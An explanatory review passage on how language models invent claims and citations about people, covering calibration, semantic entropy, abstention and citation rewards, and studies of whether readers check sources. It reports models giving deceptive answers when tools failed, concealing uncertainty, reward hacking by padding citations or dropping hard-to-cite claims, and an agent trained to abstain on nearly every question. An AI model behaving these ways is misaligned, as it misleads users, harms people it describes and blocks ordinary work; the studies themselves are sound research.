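The same card also gives results for the biography prompts from FActScore. According to OpenAI, 24.2% of o3's claims were false with web search off, compared with 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking. With search on, gpt-5-thinking also made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. This is a large improvement in claims about people, but the prompts ask only about notable individuals. Even at a 3.7% error rate, a 30-claim biography has about a two in three chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent.

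The grader was o3 itself, which listed the claims and checked them on the web. In a separate test on real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI compared a similar automatic grader with human checkers and found 75% agreement. OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to be right. For private people, both the grader and the human checkers would find little on the web to check claims against.

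### The cards of 2026

More recent system cards report fewer errors but contain less about people. OpenAI's July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy only on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors in this test than GPT-5.5. The August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), added a set of fact-heavy prompts and a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. The new Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets.

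OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) returned to testing only on user-flagged conversations and found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, also lists those conversations as its only hallucination test. Some of them must involve named people, but OpenAI gives no separate error rate for those. Because the conversations were chosen for older models' failures, the test may also favour a new model that makes different mistakes rather than fewer.

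According to hugobowne's summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview counts calibration as part of honesty and separates hallucinations about facts from hallucinations about the model's input. The model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. The summary doesn't mention any test specific to people.

Unfortunately, these OpenAI tests include nothing like PersonQA or the biography prompts. A model could improve by 60% on medical and legal questions without getting any better at declining to describe a stranger.

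### One man's biography

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) is a simpler test. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, asked models for his own biography, without web search, and counted the false statements himself. His results table covers 33 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5. Thirteen made no false statements, Grok 4 made nine, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

A reader would have little reason to doubt any of the errors. Many were close to the truth. Models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 (it was 2008), placed him at the wrong French universities, and credited him with software that his students or other researchers had written. Others were flattering, such as a prestigious European grant he never received.

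An unusual strength of the test is that Monperrus knows the right answer to every question. He also says he has no namesakes, so every error is the model's own invention or confusion. But the test covers only one person, and he asked most models once, so the results are noisy. In the GPT-5 line, GPT-5 made no false statements, GPT-5.1 made two, and GPT-5.2 made none.

Counting false statements also favours short biographies. The shortest, about an eighth as long as the longest, came from gpt-5-nano, one of the thirteen models that made no false statements. One Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which Monperrus calls correct but a different kind of failure. That reply would be close to ideal if the question were about a private person.

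Monperrus considers himself representative of average people because he isn't widely known. That is doubtful, since a professor with many publications leaves models far more text to work with than a dentist does.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The most direct way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. But the model writes "80%" like any other text, and nothing guarantees that the number reflects how often it is right. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can read them instead. In an OpenAI chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's probabilities for the answers A to D on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after initial training, but less well in the version people talk to, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. Raw probabilities are also hard to use for free-form answers, because a model can phrase the same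 fact in many ways and the probability is split among them.

Another method is to ask the same question several times. When a model knows a fact, its answers tend to agree, and when it is guessing they scatter, like the three birthdays it gave for Kalai. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy in 2024. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
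2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. "In 2019" and "The board suspended her in 2019" belong together. An entailment model decides whether each answer follows from the other.
3. Calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of the answers in each group.

If nine of ten answers give 2019 as the year the board suspended Reyl and one gives 2016, the entropy is 0.33. If five give 2019, three give 2016 and two give 2021, it is 1.03. Ten different years would produce an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues also applied the idea to biographies. They split each one into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether the model answered them consistently.

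Semantic entropy can only detect errors that vary between answers. If fifty websites copied the same false rumour about Reyl, a model may repeat it every time, and the entropy will be zero. Namesakes could raise or lower the entropy. If the answers are split between the coastal and the inland dentist, the entropy will be high, which usefully shows that there are two of them. But if the model's training text covers only the inland one, its answers will agree and be about the wrong woman. The tests don't seem to have included either case.

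The same method works on references. Ayush Agrawal and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked models who wrote a work the models had cited. The names mostly agree when the work is real and tend to change when it is invented. The check needs no search engine, so a chatbot could run it before showing a citation.

A third approach is to examine the model's internal activity while it writes a statement. Several studies, which Kalai and Vempala review, found that this activity helps predict whether the statement is true. Using it takes much less computation than generating ten extra answers, but requires access to the model's internals.

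### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a finding about names. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and tracing how one feature affects another.

The model declines to answer by default. A group of features that promote the response "I can't answer" is active for questions in general. When a question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, the basketball player, a second group of features, for known answers, suppresses the first and the model answers. The second group didn't suppress the first for an invented name, Michael Batkin, and the model said it could not identify him. When the researchers artificially activated the second group, the model answered that Batkin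 plays chess.

The mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote. According to the researchers, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, but the model couldn't recall what he had written, so it guessed a plausible paper from his field.

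If this holds more widely, the people most at risk of invented claims are those whose names a model recognises but about whom it has learned little, such as local politicians and mid-career academics, rather than celebrities or complete strangers. Monperrus fits that description, and the errors about him are consistent with this explanation. A private person who shares a celebrity's name might also be at risk, because the familiar name alone could switch off the refusal, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test namesakes. They examined a handful of prompts on a model that is now old, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

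### Training models to express doubt

If ordinary grading teaches models to guess, a different reward during training should discourage guessing. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their models write an answer and then a confidence, *q*, between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. Stating 50% confidence averages 0.45, and stating 70% averages 0.49, the highest possible average. In general, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals the probability *p* that the answer is right. That reward is *p*², so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning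 made calibration worse, while this reward improved it with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions absent from training.

This reward never favours abstaining, because *p*² is never negative. The model gives a confidence with its answer, and somebody else must decide what confidence is too low for the answer to be shown. *TruthRL*, by Zhepei Wei and colleagues (2025), builds abstention into the reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with *t* = 0.5. The trained models gave fewer false answers than models trained with ordinary rewards, but a 50% threshold would be far too low for an accusation against a named person.

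OpenAI used a related method for GPT-5. It gave the model impossible tasks, for instance ones where a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't do them. When a web browsing tool failed, gpt-5-thinking gave a deceptive answer in 11% of tests, compared with 61% for o3. When the question was about a missing image, the rates were 9% for gpt-5-thinking and 87% for o3.

The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable or too vague to answer. The new model abstained on 53% of the questions it should have declined, up from 44%. Noticing a tool error is much easier than noticing a gap in one's own knowledge, and a question about Reyl with no search available requires the second. A model can also avoid the problem by saying that it couldn't search. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra to mention that its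 search tool was unavailable.

Some evidence suggests that models conceal uncertainty. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would show 10% fewer cases of "concealed uncertainty" in ChatGPT than GPT-5.5. This modest change is uncertain because the company used a lenient statistical test and did not correct for the number of behaviours it compared. Training studies that reward models for citing their sources face a related problem, since a model may learn to produce whatever the grader accepts.

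### A warning without a source

Suppose all of this worked, and a perfectly calibrated chatbot said it was 95% confident that the board suspended Reyl in 2019. The patient would know roughly how far to trust the claim, but not whether the confidence came from the board's order or from a rumour that happened to be true. Reyl would gain even less, because she would have no page to correct and no way to dispute a percentage.

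An accusation can harm the person it names even when it is stated with low confidence. "There is a 30% chance that Ana Reyl was suspended" might be well calibrated, but few dentists are ever suspended, so most patients would take it as a reason to go elsewhere. In seven out of ten such cases, they would be avoiding a dentist who had never been suspended. A chatbot does better to use the probability to decide what to do next, without stating it. It could search the dental board's website, ask which Ana Reyl the patient means, or reply that it has no reliable information about her.

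## Training experiments: can models learn to cite without inventing sources?

Besides training models to state their confidence, developers could train them to name their sources by rewarding answers that include citations. But references follow a rigid pattern of names, title, publisher and year, and a model can learn to produce that pattern whether or not it has information about a work that fits. A model trained on many disciplinary orders can easily write "Dental Board Order 19-447" even if no such order exists.

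### Invented references on request

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science. Software then looked for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. Of 331,809 usable references, 50.3% matched no real work. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The software compared only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors passed.

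The share of invented references rose steadily with the publication year the model gave, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. Part of this rise is unsurprising, because models released in 2025 had learned little or nothing about that year's papers, so nearly any reference they dated to 2025 had to be a guess. The real papers they named most consistently were famous ones that appear often in training text. In this respect, a private person's disciplinary record is more like an obscure recent paper than a famous one.

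All 13 models ran with and without web search, which was switched on through a third-party service, and the yearly figures combine the two. Search made little difference on average (54.8% of references were invented with it, and 52.7% without it), and GPT-5 did much worse with it. These results would be strange if the models had really searched. Xu and colleagues warn that the setting may not have activated the companies' own search tools, so the models probably answered mostly from their weights.

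The prompt also required an exact number of references and did not allow an empty list. A model that could recall only six suitable papers could not stop there without breaking the instructions. The rates therefore show what models do when they must fill a quota and don't measure how often chatbots invent sources in ordinary use.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training encourages models to invent citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for, in this case by giving an answer that looks sourced but isn't. He compared base models with later, chatbot versions of the same models, using 900 questions on American case law, science and medicine.

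Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the later ones. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the later models but not in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The gap between the two effects was 28.4 points in a corrected analysis but 12.6 in the preregistered one, so its size is uncertain.

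These results fit the idea that training rewards invention, but Naboulsi doesn't consider it proven. He had predicted that training would raise fabrication most where sources are obscure or don't exist, and it didn't. The pattern could also arise because chatbots learn to do what users ask, and the user asked for citations. The base models probably also wrote fewer references, which left less to fabricate. To settle this, someone would have to train the same model with different rewards and compare the results.

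### When inventing a source pays

A short calculation shows when a reward would favour invention. Its numbers are an illustration and don't describe any company's training. Suppose that a model knows no source for a claim. It earns *r* points if a checker accepts its citation, loses *c* points if the checker rejects it, and gets nothing for abstaining. If the checker wrongly accepts a share *f* of invented sources, the average score for inventing one is

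*f* × *r* − (1 − *f*) × *c*

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when *f* > *c*/(*r* + *c*). If the penalty for a rejected citation equals the reward for an accepted one (*r* = *c* = 1), inventing is better than abstaining once the checker misses more than half of the inventions. If the penalty is four times the reward, the checker would have to miss more than 80%. If there is no penalty, inventing is better whenever the checker misses any. The algebra is the same as in the scoring rule for abstention, with the chance of fooling the checker in place of the chance of being right.

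A checker that only counts citations accepts every invented one, so *f* is 100% and no penalty helps. Naboulsi trained a small scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about which sources existed. It scored the chatbots' output higher than the base models' 86% of the time, mainly because the chatbots cited more.

Language models can be poor checkers too. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, and asked whether each was real and accurate. On average, the models caught 23 of the 50 invalid references, which makes *f* about 54%, and accepted only 15 of the 50 valid ones. With *r* = *c* = 1, training against such a checker would teach a model to prefer invented references, because an invalid reference would earn an average of 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 points and a valid one 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40.

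This test was hard because every invalid reference had already got past peer reviewers, and some were real papers with garbled titles, which a checker might reasonably accept. A current model with a working search tool should do much better. But before using a judge model in training, a developer still needs to measure *f* on sources like those the trained model will cite, because a judge that can recognise real computer science papers may not be able to tell which dental board orders exist.

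### Naming documents from the weights

Some researchers have trained models to name the training document a fact came from, without running a search. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, built 100,000 short documents from biographies of invented people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, such as where Lora Johnston worked and what Isaiah Brown studied. The document's label combined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

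A small model with 1.1 billion weights learned the documents together with their labels. It then practised answering questions about half of the documents, attaching a label to each answer. When tested on the other half, it answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and it ranked the right document first for 47.3% of those correct answers. It therefore gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of the test questions.

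When the label appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model mostly failed to connect it with individual facts. Repeating the label after every sentence worked, but lengthened the training text by about 80%. A less demanding remedy was to place the label once at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document before giving it.

When two people shared a surname, the model's ten most likely labels for one hardly overlapped with its ten for the other, so it was not choosing labels from the surname alone. This is mildly encouraging for telling namesakes apart, but the people in each pair had different first names. Two dentists both called Ana Reyl would be a much harder test.

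Real documents are longer and repeat one another. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CITE PRETRAIN*, used about 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, ordinary web pages, scientific papers and a set of fictional documents, with titles as labels. Their baseline, passive indexing, adds the title to the end of each document. Active indexing also trains the model on synthetic questions and answers in two directions:

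- **Forward:** the question names the document and asks for a fact. For example, "What happened to Ana Reyl, according to the *State Dental Board Annual Report 2019*?"
- **Backward:** the question asks for facts, and the answer gives the title after each one. A program writes these questions from two to four related passages, so the model has to combine documents.

The table shows citation precision for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

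| Documents | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Backward training helped more than forward training, and combining them was usually best. Larger models also did better. But even with active indexing, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 7B model's citations were wrong. The true figure may be slightly lower, because the scoring accepted only one title per question for scientific papers and fictional documents. In 7% of the examples checked from a related model, the model had cited another document that also supported the answer.

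None of these wrong citations named an invented document, because in both studies the software let the model generate only labels that existed in the training collection. GPT-4.1, which could write any title, scored 23.0% on the Wikipedia questions and 0% on those about web pages and scientific papers. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4.1 because a language model had made up some of the web pages' titles for the benchmark, and nobody outside the study could have known them.

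The model had much more difficulty applying its knowledge to new test questions than memorising titles. In a version trained only on the fictional documents, active indexing ranked the right title first 95.2% of the time when the model was given the whole document, but only 54.2% of the time when it was given just a question and its own answer. Under passive indexing, repeating the documents more often raised accuracy with the whole document from 27.0% to 74.6% but lowered accuracy with just the question and answer from 7.8% to 6.0%. Testing only whether a model can match documents to titles would therefore greatly overstate how well it can cite.

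Many of the wrong citations looked plausible. When asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to communications technology, one model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" instead of the document about Boston. Huang and colleagues call this a title lure. The equivalent for Reyl would be a claim about her suspension that cites "Disciplinary Actions Against Dentists, 2019", a real document that doesn't mention her.

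Huang and colleagues argue that a correct title shows both that the document supports the fact and that the model learned the fact there. The second claim is plausible for the fictional documents, because the facts appeared only in those documents and in the synthetic questions made from them. It is much weaker for Wikipedia, because Qwen had probably learned many of those facts from many different pages before the experiment began, and could have attached a matching title. Retraining the model without the named document would be a better test, as would the influence methods used to trace claims to training data.

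### Citing retrieved text

Most work on training models to cite gives them documents to cite from. The best-known early systems were WebGPT, which Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2021, and GopherCite, which Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022. GopherCite supported its answers with short quotations and could decline to answer when it was unsure. Both systems learned from human feedback, which is expensive to collect, particularly when each judgment requires reading a long document.

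Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, replaced the human judges with a removal test. They started from a model with 8 billion weights that could already cite numbered sentences in a document. For each statement in an answer, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model proposes ten possible sets of sentences to cite.
2. The software computes how likely the model would be to make the same statement from the cited sentences alone, and from everything except the cited sentences.
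3. The reward is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.
4. The set with the highest reward replaces the original citation, and training teaches the model to prefer the new version.

We can illustrate this reward with the statement that the board suspended Reyl in 2019, using the invented figures from the ContextCite example. The sources are the board's order, a newspaper report and the practice's website, which is irrelevant.

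| Cited | Probability from the cited text alone | Probability from the rest | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order | 88.1% | 73.1% | 0.19 |
| The order and the report | 95.3% | 1.8% | 3.97 |
| The order, the report and the website | 95.3% | 1.8% | 3.97 |

The reward strongly favours citing both useful sources, because if only one is cited, the model could still have made the statement from the other. Adding the useless third source does not change the reward. In practice, small random differences decide such ties, and a longer citation is less likely to omit something useful. The reward therefore needs a separate limit on length, and Chuang and colleagues excluded most sets of more than 384 tokens.

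That limit did not prevent padding. The winning citations were slightly longer than the originals, so a model in training could learn that longer was better. Training left the model worse at citing. Its precision on the multi-document questions from HotpotQA fell from 77.9% to 62.9%, and its average citation across all the test sets grew from 84 tokens to 153.

The researchers fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they were as long as the preferred ones. Length then no longer distinguished the two, and precision rose to 82.3%. The model still padded its citations somewhat, and their average length grew to 106 tokens. When the researchers trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, the average reached 195 tokens and most of the improvement disappeared.

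Across five sets of questions, the balanced training raised the combined score for citation precision and recall (F1) from 73.8 to 77.9, with almost no effect on answer quality. The training rewarded reliance, but GPT-4o graded the results on support. The results therefore show that the citations matched the statements better, but not how much more faithful the citations became.

The method also chooses citations only after the model has written the statement. If the model has written that the board suspended Reyl for theft, but the suspension order gives poor record-keeping as the reason, the training can change which sentences the model cites but not the accusation.

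### Rewards for search agents

Developers usually train search agents with reinforcement learning on a mixture of rewards. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final answer lets agents take shortcuts and make false statements along the way. Its reward also depends on whether an agent's evidence is complete and connected. This could help with questions about people, where models may leave out the page that establishes who the person is.

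*DR Tulu* (2025) has a more detailed reward for citations. Software checks what share of the cited passages exist in the agent's store of search results. A judge model gives each claim 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, and the claim gets full marks if it doesn't. This stops a model from losing points for leaving common knowledge uncited, but it also makes the reward depend on the judge's decisions about what needs a source.

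*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 60% of its citation reward for support and 40% for structure. A report with perfectly formed citations that support none of its claims could still earn 0.4 out of 1. Its judge may rate a statement "fully supported" when the source covers "most information" in it. As with the judge in *Verified Misguidance*, a sentence about a person could therefore pass even if the source doesn't support its most damaging detail.

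Some developers expect models to exploit these rewards. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer reviews of scientific papers, penalises answers with more than 3.5 citations per source. It also gives a point when the citations in the text exactly match the reference list. An invented paper in both places would pass that check, so the reward includes a separate check against outside sources. The 3.5 limit is a precaution, and the size of the problem it prevents is unknown.

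A model could also raise its score by making only claims that are easy to cite. Suppose a biography of Reyl contains three fully supported claims and one partly supported claim, that an appeal board later reduced her suspension. Under *DR Tulu*'s scoring for support, the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. Leaving out the appeal raises the average to 1 but makes the biography less fair to her. Other parts of the reward are based on the report's content and may offset this. Measurements of gaming seem to cover only padding, so it isn't clear whether trained models drop such claims.

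*Proof-of-Use* (2025) addresses reliance more directly. It gives no citation reward to a model that answers without using a search tool, and it adds a reward based on how the model responds when the software alters the evidence. This resembles the experiments in which researchers changed a date in a document to see whether the answer changed too. Training this way rewards an agent for using the board's order, whereas an agent rewarded only for citing pages that support its answer can recall the suspension from memory and then look for a matching page.

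### Which safeguards remove fabricated sources?

Developers can restrict what a model may cite, check its citations afterwards, reward it for abstaining, or test it on questions with no valid source. These measures have different effects on fabricated sources and misattributed claims.

| Safeguard | Fabricated sources | Misattributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Citing only from a closed list | Removes them | Leaves them, and may add some |
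| Checking existence in code | Removes those that a complete database can rule out | Leaves them |
| Paying for abstention | Reduces the incentive to invent | Reduces the incentive if the checker also tests support |
| Testing on questions with no valid source | Reveals them | Reveals them |

**A closed list** of sources is the most reliable protection against fabrication. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small search agent to find the paper cited at a given point in a scientific text. The agent must choose a paper it has already retrieved, so it can pick the wrong one but can't make one up. The restriction on titles in the studies by Khalifa and Huang works the same way.

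If a model has to cite a source from a closed list and none of them supports the claim, it will misattribute the claim instead of fabricating a source. That could be worse for Reyl, because a real order about another dentist is harder to spot as a mistake than an order that doesn't exist. A closed list should therefore always include the option of citing nothing.

**Checking in code that a source exists** is easy where there is a good database. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The model found each paper, and the software copied the reference from the database into a file without passing it through the model. He tested the system three times on 104 vague descriptions such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025".

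With ordinary web search, 6.7% of the references contained false details. In one, the model changed the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad". With the database, none did, and 82.7% of the references were perfect, compared with 28.2% for web search. The paper gives the copying step too much credit for eliminating false details, because they also fell to zero when the model searched the database and typed out the references itself. Copying mainly prevented the model from leaving details out.

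The wrong paper still came back in 15.7% of cases, not much less than the 18.6% with web search. Szeider attributes this to vague descriptions that fit several papers. A surname and a town create the same difficulty for Reyl, and checking whether a record exists can't resolve it. In terms of the earlier calculation, a database lookup has a very low *f* for invented references but an *f* of 100% for real ones that don't support the claim. Training a model against this check alone would therefore reward it for citing real but irrelevant pages.

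Existence checks can also reject real sources. Xu and colleagues ran their software on 2.2 million references in published papers, and it flagged 2,530. People searched for those by hand and found that 1,301 were real, which is more than half of the flags but only about one false alarm per 1,700 references. The false alarm rate would probably be much higher for sources that mention private people, such as local newspapers and tribunal decisions, because no single database lists them.

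**Rewarding abstention** makes inventing sources less worthwhile. If abstaining earns *a* points, inventing a source scores better on average only when the checker's miss rate *f* is above (*a* + *c*)/(*r* + *c*). With *r* = *c* = 1, setting *a* to 0.2 raises this threshold from 50% to 60%, so inventing would no longer be worthwhile with a checker that misses 54% of inventions.

The reward for abstaining is difficult to set in practice. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. An agent trained from scratch with an abstention reward of just 0.05 abstained on 99.9% of questions. The researchers explain that abstaining is far easier than a multi-step search, so the agent settled on it before it had learned to search.

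Agents that had first studied 5,000 examples of successful searches did not collapse in this way, but they still lost many right answers when the reward was fixed. Zhang and colleagues then raised the reward for abstaining on questions that an earlier version of the agent had usually got wrong, and lowered it whenever the agent began refusing too often. Wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 28%, while right answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. These results are about answers, so an equivalent experiment on whether cited sources exist would be very useful.

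An agent trained this way would probably refuse more often on subjects it knows little about. Zhang and colleagues worry that this could deprive people of information about minority cultures. But a careful developer should want frequent refusals when the question is whether a private person has a disciplinary record.

**Testing on questions with no valid source** is necessary for a developer to tell whether the other measures work, though it doesn't prevent invented sources by itself. In a third of Naboulsi's questions no correct citation existed, so any source the model offered was wrong. To confirm that none existed, he compared each item with four databases and rejected it if any title was close in wording or meaning. Khalifa and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and Szeider asked only questions that had a source, so their results can't show whether a model would withhold a citation when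 no correct one exists.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data is less dependable than testing on them. When Zhang and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, the agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of test questions, while the agent first trained on good searches refused only 1.8%.

### No tests on real, little-known people

None of these studies tested claims about real, little-known people. Khalifa and colleagues came closest, but their subjects were invented, with six facts each and no shared names. Xu and colleagues used the names of real researchers, as did Szeider, but only as paper authors. Citing sources for claims about private people should be harder, because most of them have little written about them and many share a name with someone else.

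Researchers could test whether a model invents sources by using a dental board's public register of disciplinary orders, which should be close to complete. They could choose dentists with no orders against them and ask the model for the source of each one's suspension. Every citation it gave would be fabricated or misattributed, and researchers could count the two separately. They would need to keep the names and answers private, since the test would generate false accusations about real people.

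## Studies of readers: do people check the sources?

A link protects the person described in an answer only if a reader opens it and notices that something is wrong. The judge in James Keene's case thought an overview with a citation gives readers little reason to look further. Records of real browsing suggest he was right. In experiments, links tend to make people trust an answer more, even when the links are bad.

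### Clicks in ordinary searches

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used browsing data from 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. At a rate of 1%, if 1,000 people saw an overview falsely stating that the dental board had suspended Ana Reyl, about ten would open a cited page.

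Pew's method probably missed some clicks. Pew could not see the pages its panellists had seen, so it reran their searches in April and compared the next address each person had visited with the first three links in the new overview. The links may have changed by then, and many overviews cite more than three. Pew also counted anyone who checked a claim with a second search as continuing to search. The 1% therefore measures how often people used the links, and some readers will have checked in other ways.

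People may click less on pages with overviews simply because Google shows overviews for questions that need only a short answer. Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in a follow-up with the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. After they adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, the odds of clicking on a result were still about half as high when there was an overview, although the gap was smaller for longer searches. They also point out that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more", so some people who didn't click may never have seen a link.

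A field experiment gives better evidence that the overviews themselves reduce clicks. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) studied people using Google on their own computers. The study's registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), assigns people at random to the standard summaries, a version that hides them, or Google's more AI-heavy interface. According to the trade site PPC Land, the study had 1,065 participants, and overviews cut clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% without making people any happier with their searches. The experiment measured clicks on search results in general, so it doesn't show how often people checked a citation.

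A search can succeed without a click. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, a Microsoft study (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "good abandonment" for when users leave because the results page has already answered their question. That makes sense for a search for opening hours, but the worst outcome for Reyl would look the same in the data: a patient reads a false accusation, believes it and leaves satisfied.

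### Do links raise trust by themselves?

People check few sources even when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates for any system, yet most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but the low rates are consistent with the browsing data.

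In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the links came from a web search for pages related to the answer, while for others the software picked them at random from earlier participants' questions.

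Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, citations added 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when they were random. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The net gain from random citations was only about 0.13 points, which is little more than its standard error by a rough calculation. The real uncertainty is larger, because the published analysis code treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

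Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation's number, which displayed the web address, so the share who read a source must have been lower. People trusted the answers they checked less, though they may have distrusted those answers before checking. Participants who had looked at a random citation didn't trust the chatbot any less on later questions.

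*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence on bad links. Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, by about the same amount whether the links were valid or were broken, invalid or invented. The effect was larger for people with less education. The links did encourage some checking, since participants who had them clicked more and spent longer on the page.

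Li and Aral measured trust, and the text of the answers didn't depend on the quality of the links. Their experiment therefore shows that readers didn't react to bad links, but it doesn't show that the links made them believe something false. The effect on sharing could matter a great deal to Reyl, because a friend who receives the accusation in a message may not see the links.

### Votes for more citations

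Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences between answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected such preferences for *Search Arena* on a public website, where users asked two anonymous models with web search the same question and voted for the better answer. Between March and May 2025, they gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes.

They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score. The probability that answer A beats answer B is

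1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Adding features such as length or the number of citations to the scores shows how strongly each is associated with winning. For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead in either kind of citation, on the researchers' scale, raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

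This is a correlation, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Voters also preferred longer answers, which tend to have more citations of every kind, and 800 conversations are too few to show that voters value the two kinds equally. For some of the "irrelevant" citations, the claim departed only subtly from the page. But there is no sign that voters penalised citations that failed to support the text.

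Training a model on votes like these would do little to encourage accurate citation. By the figures above, an irrelevant citation is worth about 96% as much as a supporting one, and it is much easier to find. In the earlier calculation about invented sources, the voter would be the checker and would miss nearly every bad citation. Miroyan and colleagues didn't train a model this way, so the size of the effect is unknown. A developer could avoid the problem by using votes only for matters such as clarity and scoring citations separately, with a judge that reads the cited pages.

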